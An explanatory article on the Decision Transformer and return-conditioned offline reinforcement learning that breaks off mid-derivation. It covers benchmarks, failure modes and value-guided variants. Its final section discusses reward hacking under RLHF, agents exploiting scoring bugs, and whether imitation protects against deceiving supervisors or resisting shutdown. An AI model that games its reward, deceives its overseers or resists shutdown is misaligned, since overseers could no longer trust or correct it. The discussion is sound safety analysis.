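# Decision Transformer (2021): reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, and whether predictors become agents

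## How the Decision Transformer turns predictions into actions

The Decision Transformer is a method for training a machine to make a series of decisions by having it predict recorded ones. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the kind of neural network that predicts the next word of a text on recordings of video games and simulated robots, with each moment labelled with the reward still to come. To make the trained network act, the user enters a high reward and carries out the action the network predicts. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, but it leaves out most of that field's usual techniques.

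### Learning from recordings

A reinforcement-learning task runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ (the picture on a game screen, or the joint angles of a robot), the system takes an action $a_t$, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward $r_t$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is a policy whose return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, is as high as possible on average. The Decision Transformer also needs the return-to-go, which counts only the rewards from the present step onwards:

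$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a standard tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes the offline version, in which the system learns from existing data without trying anything new. This is useful in places like hospitals, which have years of treatment records but cannot assign doses at random to see what happens.

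The standard approach, online or offline, is temporal-difference learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return-to-go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each step in the data it moves that estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. The target contains another of the algorithm's own estimates, and this practice of learning a guess from a guess has the name bootstrapping. Together with a neural network and data from some other policy, it makes up what the field calls the "deadly triad", a combination known to make learning unstable.

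Suppose an offline dataset contains only one action in state $s_{t+1}$, truly worth 5, and the network happens to output 9 for an action nobody ever tried. The maximum is then 9, and the error carries back to the estimate for the step before, and to the one before that. A system learning by trial and error would try the action and correct its estimate, but a system limited to a fixed dataset can't. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes these errors compounding along the episode and cites experiments in which standard algorithms trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the mediocre policy that had generated the data. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the main rival in the 2021 experiments, addresses this with a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the data rarely contain.

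Behaviour cloning avoids these problems by ignoring reward. It trains a network to output the recorded action for each recorded state, which is ordinary supervised learning and just as stable. But it copies bad actions as faithfully as good ones. The Decision Transformer is trained the same way, with the return-to-go as an added input.

That idea dates from 2019, when Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* proposed giving the network reward as an input, whereas standard methods predict it. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built a working version that took commands of the form "this much return in this many steps". Kumar, Peng and Levine arrived at nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), by observing that a mediocre trajectory is still a good example of how to get a mediocre return. Their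 network had three layers and took in the current state but no earlier ones, and they reported that it performed well below the best standard methods. Both systems collected new episodes during training, whereas Chen and colleagues used fixed recordings and gave the network a stretch of history.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced a closely related model, the Trajectory Transformer, at about the same time. It predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and divides every continuous quantity into bins so that it can treat each value like a word. Unlike the Decision Transformer, it plans by search, generating many candidate continuations and keeping those with the highest predicted reward. This can take several seconds per action when the context is long.

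### From a sequence to an action

A transformer turns each item of a sequence, a token, into a vector and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called self-attention. Every token $i$ gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle\big)\, v_j .$$

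The weight on token $j$ is large when its key matches the query. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask used in GPT language models. It restricts each position to drawing on itself and earlier positions, which allows the network to generate a sequence one item at a time.

For text the tokens are pieces of words. Here each step $t$ of a trajectory supplies three tokens, in the order

$$\hat R_t \;\to\; s_t \;\to\; a_t,$$

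and the steps follow one another from the first to the last.

Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on the return desired from that point on, which past rewards don't specify. Since $\hat R_t$ comes before $a_t$ in the sequence, the causal mask lets the model use it to predict the action. During training, $\hat R_t$ is computed after the episode has ended, and at test time a desired return is put in the same position.

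The network takes in the last $K$ timesteps as $3K$ tokens, one each for the return, state and action at every step. Separate learned linear layers convert returns, states and actions to vectors, though game screens first go through a small image-processing network. The model then adds a learned vector for each timestep to all three of its tokens, whereas a language model gives every token its own position. The model cannot use anything older than $K$ steps, and *Decision Titan* (2026), a project that adds a long-term memory to the design, still names the limited window as a weakness. The networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and the one for simulated robots had three layers and a single attention head.

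Training draws stretches of $K$ steps from the recordings and penalises the network for wrong actions only. For a choice among buttons the penalty is the cross-entropy,

$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1},\, s_{t-K+1},\, a_{t-K+1},\, \dots,\, \hat R_t,\, s_t\big),$$

averaged over the steps, and for continuous quantities such as motor torques it is the squared error. The network could also predict states and returns, but the team did not find that necessary. No estimate of value appears anywhere, so there is nothing to bootstrap, and no need for a discount factor.

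Srivastava and colleagues give a formula that makes plain what such a network learns. With few enough states and actions one could skip the network and count. The probability of action $a$, given state $s$ and a desired return over a desired number of steps, is

$$\frac{\text{recorded segments from } s \text{ with that return and length, starting with } a}{\text{all recorded segments from } s \text{ with that return and length}} .$$

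Their toy example has a state $s_0$ where action $a_1$ earns 2 and leads to a second state, from which the only move earns −1, while action $a_2$ earns 1 and ends the episode. The command "get 1 in one step" selects $a_2$, and "get 1 in two steps" selects $a_1$. The Decision Transformer cannot be given a number of steps. If it were trained on both episodes equally often and asked for a return of 1 from $s_0$, it would give each first move a probability of one half. It reproduces the mix of behaviour in the training episodes that had the requested return.

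Running the model takes a short loop. The user sets a target return and supplies the starting state, the network predicts an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before going round again. Take an invented task of three steps whose best recorded episodes earned 10:

| Step | Return-to-go entered | Input to the network | Reward received | Remainder |
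|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10, $s_1$ | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10, $s_1$, $a_1$, 7, $s_2$ | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 10, $s_1$, $a_1$, 7, $s_2$, $a_2$, 2, $s_3$ | 2 | 0 |

The episode earns the 10 the user asked for. If the second reward had been 1 instead of 5, the return-to-go at step 3 would have been 6, and the network would have given its best prediction of the action that goes with that value in that state, even if no recorded last move had earned more than 2. Code outside the network subtracts each reward from the return-to-go, and no part of the loop searches for an action that would make up the shortfall.

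### The shortest-path demonstration

Chen and colleagues introduced the idea with the task of finding the shortest path to a goal node in a random graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. Each step has a reward of −1 until the model reaches the goal, so the return-to-go at any node is minus the number of steps left. The training data were 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no expert demonstrations. The trained model generated paths close to the shortest possible.

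Some of those paths reproduced a segment of a random walk that had happened to take the short route. But 15.8% of the generated paths matched no segment of any walk, because the model had stitched them together from different walks. If one walk goes from the start to node X and another goes from X straight to the goal, a model prompted again for a high return at X can follow the first walk to X and the second from there. Temporal-difference learning routinely combines paths this way because it passes a good value at X back to every state that leads there, but the Decision Transformer did so through sequence prediction alone.

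The demonstration also relied on a prior that favored short paths, though nobody told the model how short the best path was. At each node, the model predicted a distribution over returns, and the team multiplied it by a prior that gives a path of $k$ steps the weight $(11-k)^{10}$. A two-step path gains a factor of $(9/6)^{10}$, about 58, over a five-step one. The procedure therefore chose, at every node, the best return that was still likely under the model's predictions. The benchmark experiments used no such prior. The user picked one target return at the start and the loop only subtracted from it, so the stitching result should not be assumed to hold there. On AntMaze, a set of maze tasks that reward only arrival at the goal and require joining pieces of different trajectories, Janner and colleagues list the Decision Transformer at 0.0 in four of the five mazes, with an average of 11.8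 against 44.9 for CQL.

### Benchmark scores

The first benchmarks were four Atari games. The data was 1% of the 50 million steps an earlier game-playing system took while learning. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. The Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning scores are averages over three training runs, and the CQL scores come from the CQL paper.

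| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 ± 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Chen and colleagues call the Decision Transformer competitive with CQL in three of four games, which is fair, but the evidence is thin. Its lead on Breakout is smaller than the spread between runs, and the methods being compared all play Seaquest very poorly. On Qbert, the Decision Transformer lost to CQL by a factor of seven and did no better than behavior cloning.

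The second set came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and had simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) learning to run or hop. Each body has three datasets: the output of a middling policy about a third as good as an expert, everything a learner experienced on its way to that level, and a mix of middling and expert play. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets, CQL 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4. The team added its own reaching task in the same three versions, and over all twelve settings the averages were 69.2, 54.2 and 47.7 respectively. Rawat compares the Decision Transformer's 74.7 from the nine datasets with CQL's 54.2 from all twelve, which nearly doubles the nine-dataset lead from 10.8 points to 20.5.

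Even the smaller lead disappeared when the methods were compared on the same version of the datasets. The 2021 comparison took its CQL scores from the original CQL paper, which had used an older version that generally yields lower scores. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) compared all methods on the newer version, where CQL scored a total of 698.5 over the nine datasets and the Decision Transformer scored 672.6, or 77.6 against 74.7 on average. Most of the change came from a few scores, such as CQL's score for Hopper on the learner's-experience data, which rose from 48.6 to 95.0. Standard methods have since improved further, and *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports totals above 800 for several value-based algorithms with larger networks. The results still support the more modest claim that a sequence predictor with no value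 estimates came within a few points of the best specialised algorithm of its day, which was surprising in 2021.

Its clearest wins came where reward arrives late. In a grid world called Key-to-Door the player passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and the door pays out only if the player picked up the key at the beginning. Trained on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, CQL 13.3% and behaviour cloning 1.6%. The team also modified the Hopper datasets so that the whole return arrived at the last step. CQL fell to single digits on all three, while the Decision Transformer lost at most seven points. This is what the method's design would lead one to expect. Temporal-difference learning has to pass the news of a reward backwards one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go label puts it at every step from the outset.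 (Cloning only the successful episodes did equally well in Key-to-Door, a comparison that matters for what return conditioning really contributes.)

### How much of the history matters

Context length made a large difference on Atari. With $K=1$, where the network gets only the current return-to-go and state, the Breakout score was 73.9. It rose to 183.2 at $K=10$ and 267.5 at $K=30$, then fell to 196.7 at $K=50$. The Pong score was 2.4 at $K=1$ and 106.1 at $K=50$. This seems surprising because each Atari state already contains several consecutive frames, which reinforcement-learning practice generally treats as all the information a player needs. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that longer contexts help because the recordings come from a learner that changed over time. The recordings therefore mix many policies, and a stretch of history may reveal which one is acting. A network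 that can tell a clumsy early player from a skilled late one can better predict the next move. On the running and hopping tasks, context lengths of 5, 20 and 100 gave similar results.

In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that of the returns-to-go in the history, only the latest matters for the prediction. Consecutive returns-to-go differ by exactly the reward between them, $\hat R_t - \hat R_{t+1} = r_t$, so the full list holds the same information as the latest entry plus the past rewards. In the standard theory of decision-making, past observations and actions already determine everything relevant about the present situation, so the past rewards are redundant. Wang, Liu and colleagues allow exceptions for tasks where the reward reveals something the observations do not, and for tasks where it may help the network learn to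 distinguish states that look alike but lead to very different rewards.

They checked this by masking every return token except the latest, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points on the nine running and hopping datasets. In a second change, they removed the returns from the sequence, which shortens it from $3K$ tokens to $2K$, and used the latest return to rescale the network's internal vector just before the action prediction. Scores rose on all nine datasets, by about 7.7 points on average, although a single dataset (Hopper with medium-quality data, from 68.3 to 99.4) accounts for nearly half of the total gain. Since masking alone barely changed the scores, the improvement seems to come from giving the latest return, the only one that matters, more influence on the output. Their comparison with CQL is less informative because it reuses the low figures from 2021.

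## What asking for a high return does, and when it fails

When the user enters a return of 10, the Decision Transformer predicts what the recorded players did in episodes that went on to earn 10. Bayes' rule turns that description into a formula. Write $\beta(a\mid s)$ for the base policy, the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, and $g$ for the return-to-go the user enters. There are two ways to write the probability that a recorded player in state $s$ took action $a$ and then earned $g$:

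$$\beta(a\mid s)\,P(g\mid s,a) \;=\; P(g\mid s)\,P(a\mid s,g).$$

Dividing by $P(g\mid s)$ gives the probability of an action once the user has asked for $g$:

$$P(a\mid s,g) \;=\; \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}.$$

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive the policy that any return-conditioned model learns from unlimited data. The model takes each action's probability in the recorded data and scales it by how much more or less often the requested return followed that action than it followed the state in general.

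Suppose the recorded players in some state went left 90% of the time and right 10%, and a return of 10 followed 1% of the left moves and half of the right moves. A return of 10 then follows 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of all visits to the state. When asked for a return of 10, the model goes right with probability 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. That is a big improvement on the players' 10%, though always going right would be better still.

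So the model reweights recorded behaviour and does not search for the best action. An action that nobody took has a recorded probability of zero, and no target return can raise it. A neural network may extrapolate, but the formula gives no reason to trust the result. Much of what goes wrong with the method comes from the term $P(g\mid s,a)$, which also depends on what the recorded players did after the action, and they may have played badly.

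### Cloning the best trajectories

If return conditioning only reweights the data, the simpler method of discarding the poor episodes and cloning the rest should work about as well. Chen and colleagues tested this on eight locomotion and reaching datasets. Cloning the best 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1.

On Atari, cloning only the best 10% of the data worked poorly. It scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 267.5 for the Decision Transformer, and 2.5 on Pong, against 106.1. In all four games it did worse than cloning all the data. The Atari dataset has only 500,000 steps, so the best tenth has 50,000, which is very little for learning to play from images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the poor episodes also help the Decision Transformer generalise.

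In Key-to-Door the two approaches were again nearly level. With 1,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% for cloning the successful episodes and 13.1% for CQL. An episode there earns either 1 or 0, so asking for 1 is almost the same as deleting the failures. The large lead over CQL therefore supports using hindsight labels in general, but is little evidence for the transformer itself.

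*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) recommended the method over both CQL and ordinary cloning where rewards are sparse or the data poor, but its three-way comparison left out filtered cloning. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments with filtered cloning included. They moved each episode's whole return to its last step and trained a small ordinary network to clone the top 10% of episodes. The network averaged 78.2 over nine locomotion datasets, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine. Many of the individual margins are smaller than the spread between runs, so "no worse" is a safer reading than "better". The small network also had half the parameters and trained about three times faster.

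One of Omori and colleagues' results does favour the Decision Transformer. When they trained it on the filtered data as well, its average fell to 72.9, which suggests that it learns something from the bad episodes.

The transformer also turned out to be optional on many tasks. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a plain two-layer network to predict actions from the current state and a desired outcome, with no history. It was competitive with transformers and temporal-difference methods in every group of tasks they tried, though comparatively weak on data from random play. The network had to be larger than usual in reinforcement learning because it must represent bad play as well as good. They suggest that this need for a larger network may explain why earlier work found simple return conditioning inadequate. Their tasks supplied compact state descriptions, not images,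 so the result does not contradict the benefit of a long history on Atari.

The choice of what to condition on affected performance considerably. In the AntMaze tasks, Emmons and colleagues conditioned their model on the goal's location instead of the return, and it outperformed every value-based method in their comparison. This approach requires knowing what the reward is given for, which conditioning on return does not.

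### Requested and achieved returns

If the network has learned how behaviour varies with return, the user should get roughly the return they ask for. Chen and colleagues varied the target widely and found a strong correlation between target and actual return on every task, with a nearly perfect match on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Asking for a return above that of the best recorded episode raised the result further only on some tasks. Their example is Seaquest, where all scores were around 2 or 3 on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

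A later test gave less favorable results. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) varied the target across the full range of each locomotion benchmark and measured the typical gap between the requested and obtained scores. The Decision Transformer's gap averaged 21.4 points overall and was 29.2 on the medium-quality HalfCheetah data. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 43 would have a gap of about 30, while one that met every target up to 43 and then levelled off would have a gap of about 25. The HalfCheetah gap is what one would expect if the target had almost no effect.

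This is unsurprising given the formula. A single policy of steady quality produced that dataset, so the return hardly depends on any one action. The ratio $P(g\mid s,a)/P(g\mid s)$ therefore stays close to 1, which leaves the model with roughly the base policy.

### When the return came from luck

A high return may follow an action because the action was good or because the player was lucky, and the formula treats both cases alike. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the consequence with a gambling task in which the player makes one move, choosing among three actions. Action $a_2$ always pays 1. Actions $a_0$ and $a_1$ are gambles that lose on average. Action $a_1$ pays 1 half the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. In the recorded data, the player chose each action a third of the time.

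The user asks for a return of 1, the best that any policy can average. The gamble $a_0$ never pays exactly 1, so it drops out, which leaves

$$P(a_1\mid g=1)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=\frac13, \qquad P(a_2\mid g=1)=\frac23 .$$

The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\tfrac13(-2.5)+\tfrac23(1)\approx-0.17$, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data does not help, because these probabilities are already exact. The episodes that earned 1 include only gambles that paid off, so they leave out the losses that would have shown how bad the gamble is on average.

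Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably meet a target only if knowing that an episode met it gives no information about how the environment's chance events turned out. The return of a single episode usually fails this condition, but the average return from a given way of playing satisfies it.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's own return with the average return of a cluster of trajectories. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters, and another predicts each next state from the history and the cluster label. Training penalises the first network when its labels help the second, which removes information about luck, and rewards it when the labels help to predict the player's actions. ESPER then trains a Decision Transformer on the cluster averages. In the gambling task, a cluster could hold all the episodes with the same action,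 so $a_1$ is assigned a return of −2.5 even in episodes where it won, and asking for a return of 1 selects only $a_2$.

Paster and colleagues also tested it on Connect Four, against an opponent that neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048 that gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average in both games is 1, and the scores are for the best target they found.

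| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's table gives 0.80 but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. ESPER scores higher either way, but whether the Decision Transformer beat CQL depends on which number is right. On 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better when trained on all five million steps of data than on 5% of them. ESPER needs a decent model of how the environment behaves, and its kind of adversarial training is sensitive to its settings.

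Locomotion and Atari, the benchmarks of the 2021 paper, are deterministic or nearly so, which is why the problem did not show up there.

### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues set out when return conditioning does work. Consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $f(s)$ be the target the user enters in state $s$. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the recorded behaviour earns exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
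2. Near-determinism: each action in each state has one standard result, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

The average return $J$ of the resulting policy then falls short of the average target by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2 .$$

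In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the shortfall disappears. If the recordings also include the best possible return from every starting state, asking for that return guarantees optimal play, which fits the good benchmark results.

Dividing by $\alpha_f$ weakens the guarantee when the requested return is rare, and the returns worth asking for tend to be rare. For example, in a task with one move and $\epsilon = 0.01$, suppose the good action returns 1 with probability 0.99, but the recorded player chose it only 1% of the time. The bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01, and the player chose it 99% of the time. Successes from each action then make up the same fraction of the data (0.01 × 0.99), so a model conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time. It averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Asking for 0, the only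 other possible return, doesn't help.

Coverage can fail even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one that begins with a choice between two branches. On the better branch, each step can earn 1, but the recorded player makes the earning move one time in ten. On the worse branch, each step can earn 0.5, and the player makes the earning move half the time. A return of $k$ needs $k$ good moves on the better branch, with probability proportional to $0.1^k$, or $2k$ good moves on the worse one, with probability proportional to $0.25^k$. For a moderate target, the return is therefore $2.5^k$ times as likely on the worse branch, so asking for a higher return makes the model give that branch a higher probability.

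Only a target return above $H/2$, which the worse branch cannot reach, favors the better branch. Episodes with returns that high occur at most once in $10^{H/2}$ recordings, or once in ten billion for a 20-step episode. A value-based method needs only to see each individual move, because it can calculate what a run of good moves would earn without having seen the whole run.

They found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves around a plane towards a goal. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, almost no random walk finished with a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to get one. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the models did well, though not as well as the best value-based method.

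### Joining trajectories

The shortest-path model joined pieces of different walks, but a prior that favoured short paths helped it. In general, return conditioning doesn't reliably join trajectories.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain why with a small example. Some recorded players start at A, and those who reach a junction C always take the wrong exit and earn nothing. Others start at B, go to C, take the correct exit and earn 1. A player starting at A should go to C and take the correct exit, and the data contain both moves. But no episode from A earned 1, so a request for a return of 1 from A matches nothing in the recordings. Even if a Decision Transformer reaches C, its history includes the journey from A, and no recorded player with that history took the correct exit.

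The long history that helps on Atari therefore hurts here. In a simulated version of the task, the two-layer RvS network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The RvS network was following the base policy until it reached a state from which the recordings led to the goal. It failed too once the researchers added trajectories that led away from the goal at the start. The Elastic Decision Transformer, a later variant, addresses this by shortening the history during play, so an unpromising beginning drops out of the input.

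The failure is sometimes only partial. In *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022) built a 6×6 grid in which the best route earns 50, and trained on 100 random episodes after removing any with a positive return. The best remaining episode earned −10. The Decision Transformer averaged 15.9 and CQL averaged 40. Yamagata and colleagues count 15.9 as a bad failure, and it is compared with CQL's result, but it is also well above any return in the data, so the model must have combined or generalised from the episodes to some extent.

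*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still calls this joining of trajectories the method's central limitation.

### Adding a value estimate

In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (November 2025), Caunhye and Jeewa trained a simulated four-legged robot with the original Decision Transformer and two value-based methods, CQL and the later Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). IQL avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. With rewards at every step, either IQL or CQL had the highest average score on each of the four datasets. With sparse rewards, the Decision Transformer led on one, the mix of middling and expert play, scoring 120.6 to CQL's 103.4 and IQL's 86.0. Its results varied less between runs, but training took 7.5 hours, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL.

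Oddly, the Decision Transformer did much worse on that same mixed dataset, scoring 90.2, when it had the full rewards. The way the sparse rewards were assigned may explain this. Caunhye and Jeewa gave a reward of 1 to the top quarter of episodes and 0 to the rest, so asking for 1 selects the top quarter, which in this dataset should be expert episodes. The result comes from one robot and four runs per setting, but it agrees with what Omori and colleagues found.

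Most recent work keeps the sequence model and adds the value estimate that Chen and colleagues left out. Yamagata and colleagues did this early by changing the labels. Their program works backwards through each recorded episode. Wherever CQL's deliberately low estimate of a state's value exceeds the return that followed, the program uses the estimate instead to label the earlier steps. In the junction example, the move from A to C would get a label of 1 because players from B had shown what C was worth.

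*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) replaces the user's target with a predicted value for the current state, so that the model is not conditioned on a return that bad luck has put out of reach. In *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe return conditioning as "essentially goal-conditioned behavior cloning" that treats lucky results as typical. Their training gives more weight to recorded actions that beat the estimated value of the state, and adds a term that pushes the model towards high-value actions. At run time, the model proposes one action for each of several targets, and the action with the highest estimated value is chosen. On a medium-sized maze designed to require joining trajectories, this method scored 60.3, against 8.2 for the original Decision Transformer and 41.8 for CQL. On the hardest AntMaze task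 they tried, however, it scored 30.0, against 70.0 for IQL.

These additions can weaken the user's control over the return. Yang and Zhang tested two earlier value-guided models and found average gaps of 34.2 and 32.8 points between requested and achieved scores, compared with 21.4 for the original Decision Transformer. The gaps were larger because the value term pushes towards the action with the highest estimated value, whatever the target. Their own model, Q-Align DT, instead penalises the network when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. Its average gap was 9.0, and with high targets it averaged 95.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 76.5 for IQL. On two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, it scored 85.6 and 76.2, against the 4.3 and 1.2 they list for the original Decision Transformer.

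All of this concedes a good deal to temporal-difference learning. The return of a whole episode does not separate skill from luck, and it can't show what a state would be worth to a better player. The remedies for poor joining that work best get that information from a value function, and with it they take back the bootstrapping, and the risk of overestimated actions, that the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. Yang and Zhang prove how far this goes for their model. If the data cover every action, then as the requested return grows without limit, the chosen action approaches

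$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a),$$

the action with the highest estimated value.

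## Is conditioning on reward safer than maximising it?

The original Decision Transformer has no equivalent of CQL's penalty on rarely seen actions. Chen and colleagues conjectured that it doesn't need one because it never optimises a learned function. Value-based algorithms choose the actions that their learned estimates score highest, so they favour actions whose value is overestimated. The team did not test this explanation.

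Alignment researchers took an interest because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, also optimises a learned function. A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that score well on it. This training reinforces outputs that the reward model overrates along with the good ones. This is a kind of reward hacking, or scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

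If a program adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's score for "cat", the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator conditioned on the caption "cat" instead produces a normal-looking cat, because it imitates pictures that people captioned that way. The hope was that an agent conditioned on a high reward would similarly produce normal, good behaviour.

The conjecture concerns only errors in an estimate of future reward, but the reward itself can also be wrong. If a few recorded players had found a bug that gives unlimited points, their episodes would have the highest returns in the data, and conditioning on the highest return would select those episodes. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious reward designer could cause unintended behaviour in a model that conditions on return.

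### What imitation protects

In 2022 alignment researchers argued that conditioning on reward may be safer than maximising it when a model is trained on human demonstrations and asked for a high score. Such a model learns without trial and error, so it breaks nothing while learning, though any offline method has this advantage. The demonstrations also reflect values that the reward leaves out. If people doing a job never knock over vases, a model of their behaviour will rarely do so, even if the reward doesn't penalise it. The same goes for deceiving the supervisor or resisting shutdown, as long as the demonstrators did neither.

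The drawback is that a model that imitates high-scoring people will do only about as well as the best of them, apart from occasional extrapolation of the kind Chen and colleagues saw on Seaquest. The approach also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, if not well, whereas RLHF only needs people who can judge the results. Safe demonstrations are plausible for running a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid.

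The protection also weakens in unfamiliar situations. A robot that drifts closer to the vase than any person did has no recorded behaviour to copy, so its next movement could be anything, which is a familiar failure of behaviour cloning. Defenders of the argument offered as weak evidence against this that image and text generators given gibberish still produced normal-looking pictures and sentences. The evidence is weaker still for a robot, since a normal arm movement in the wrong place can break the vase. Harmful behaviour may also closely resemble good behaviour. A deceptive plan might differ from an honest one in only a few actions, so a model could imitate people quite accurately and still deceive.

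### Choosing which return to ask for

How much of the protection remains depends on how the user chooses the target. The user could ask for a fixed return they would be happy with, or for a return in the top 10%, say, of those recorded. The second option makes the model a quantilizer, a system that samples from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behaviour. A third option is to weight each behaviour's probability by the exponential of its reward.

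Suppose 90% of recorded episodes contain careless work with a reward of 1, and 9% contain good work with a reward of 2. In the remaining 1%, the agent exploits a scoring bug and gets a reward of 6.

| Target | Careless | Good | Exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.14 |
| Fixed return of 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Top 10% of returns | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.40 |
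| Weighting by exp(reward) | 34.2% | 9.3% | 56.5% | 3.92 |

The fixed target avoids the exploit only because the user knew that good work earns 2. It would fail if a bug let the player set the score at will. The player could then hit exactly 2 more reliably by using the bug than by playing honestly, and the reweighting formula favours the action most likely to produce the requested return.

The quantilizer comes with a guarantee. Sampling from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, the expected harm therefore satisfies

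$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.1$, the exploit can become at most ten times as common as it was in the data, and in this example it reaches that limit. If it had appeared in one episode in a million, it could rise to at most one in 100,000. The guarantee applies to whole episodes, but a system that chose from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps could make some sequences $10^{10}$ times as likely as they were in the data.

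Exponential weighting has no such limit. If the exploit paid 10 instead of 6, its share would rise from 56.5% to 98.6%, while the quantilizer's would stay at 10%. In fact, exponential weighting gives the same policy as maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

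$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} .$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole trajectory and $\pi_0$ is the base policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $\pi^*(\tau)=\pi_0(\tau)e^{R(\tau)}/Z$ be the exponentially weighted policy, where $R$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting $\pi^*$ into the definition gives

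$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \log Z ,$$

which rearranges to

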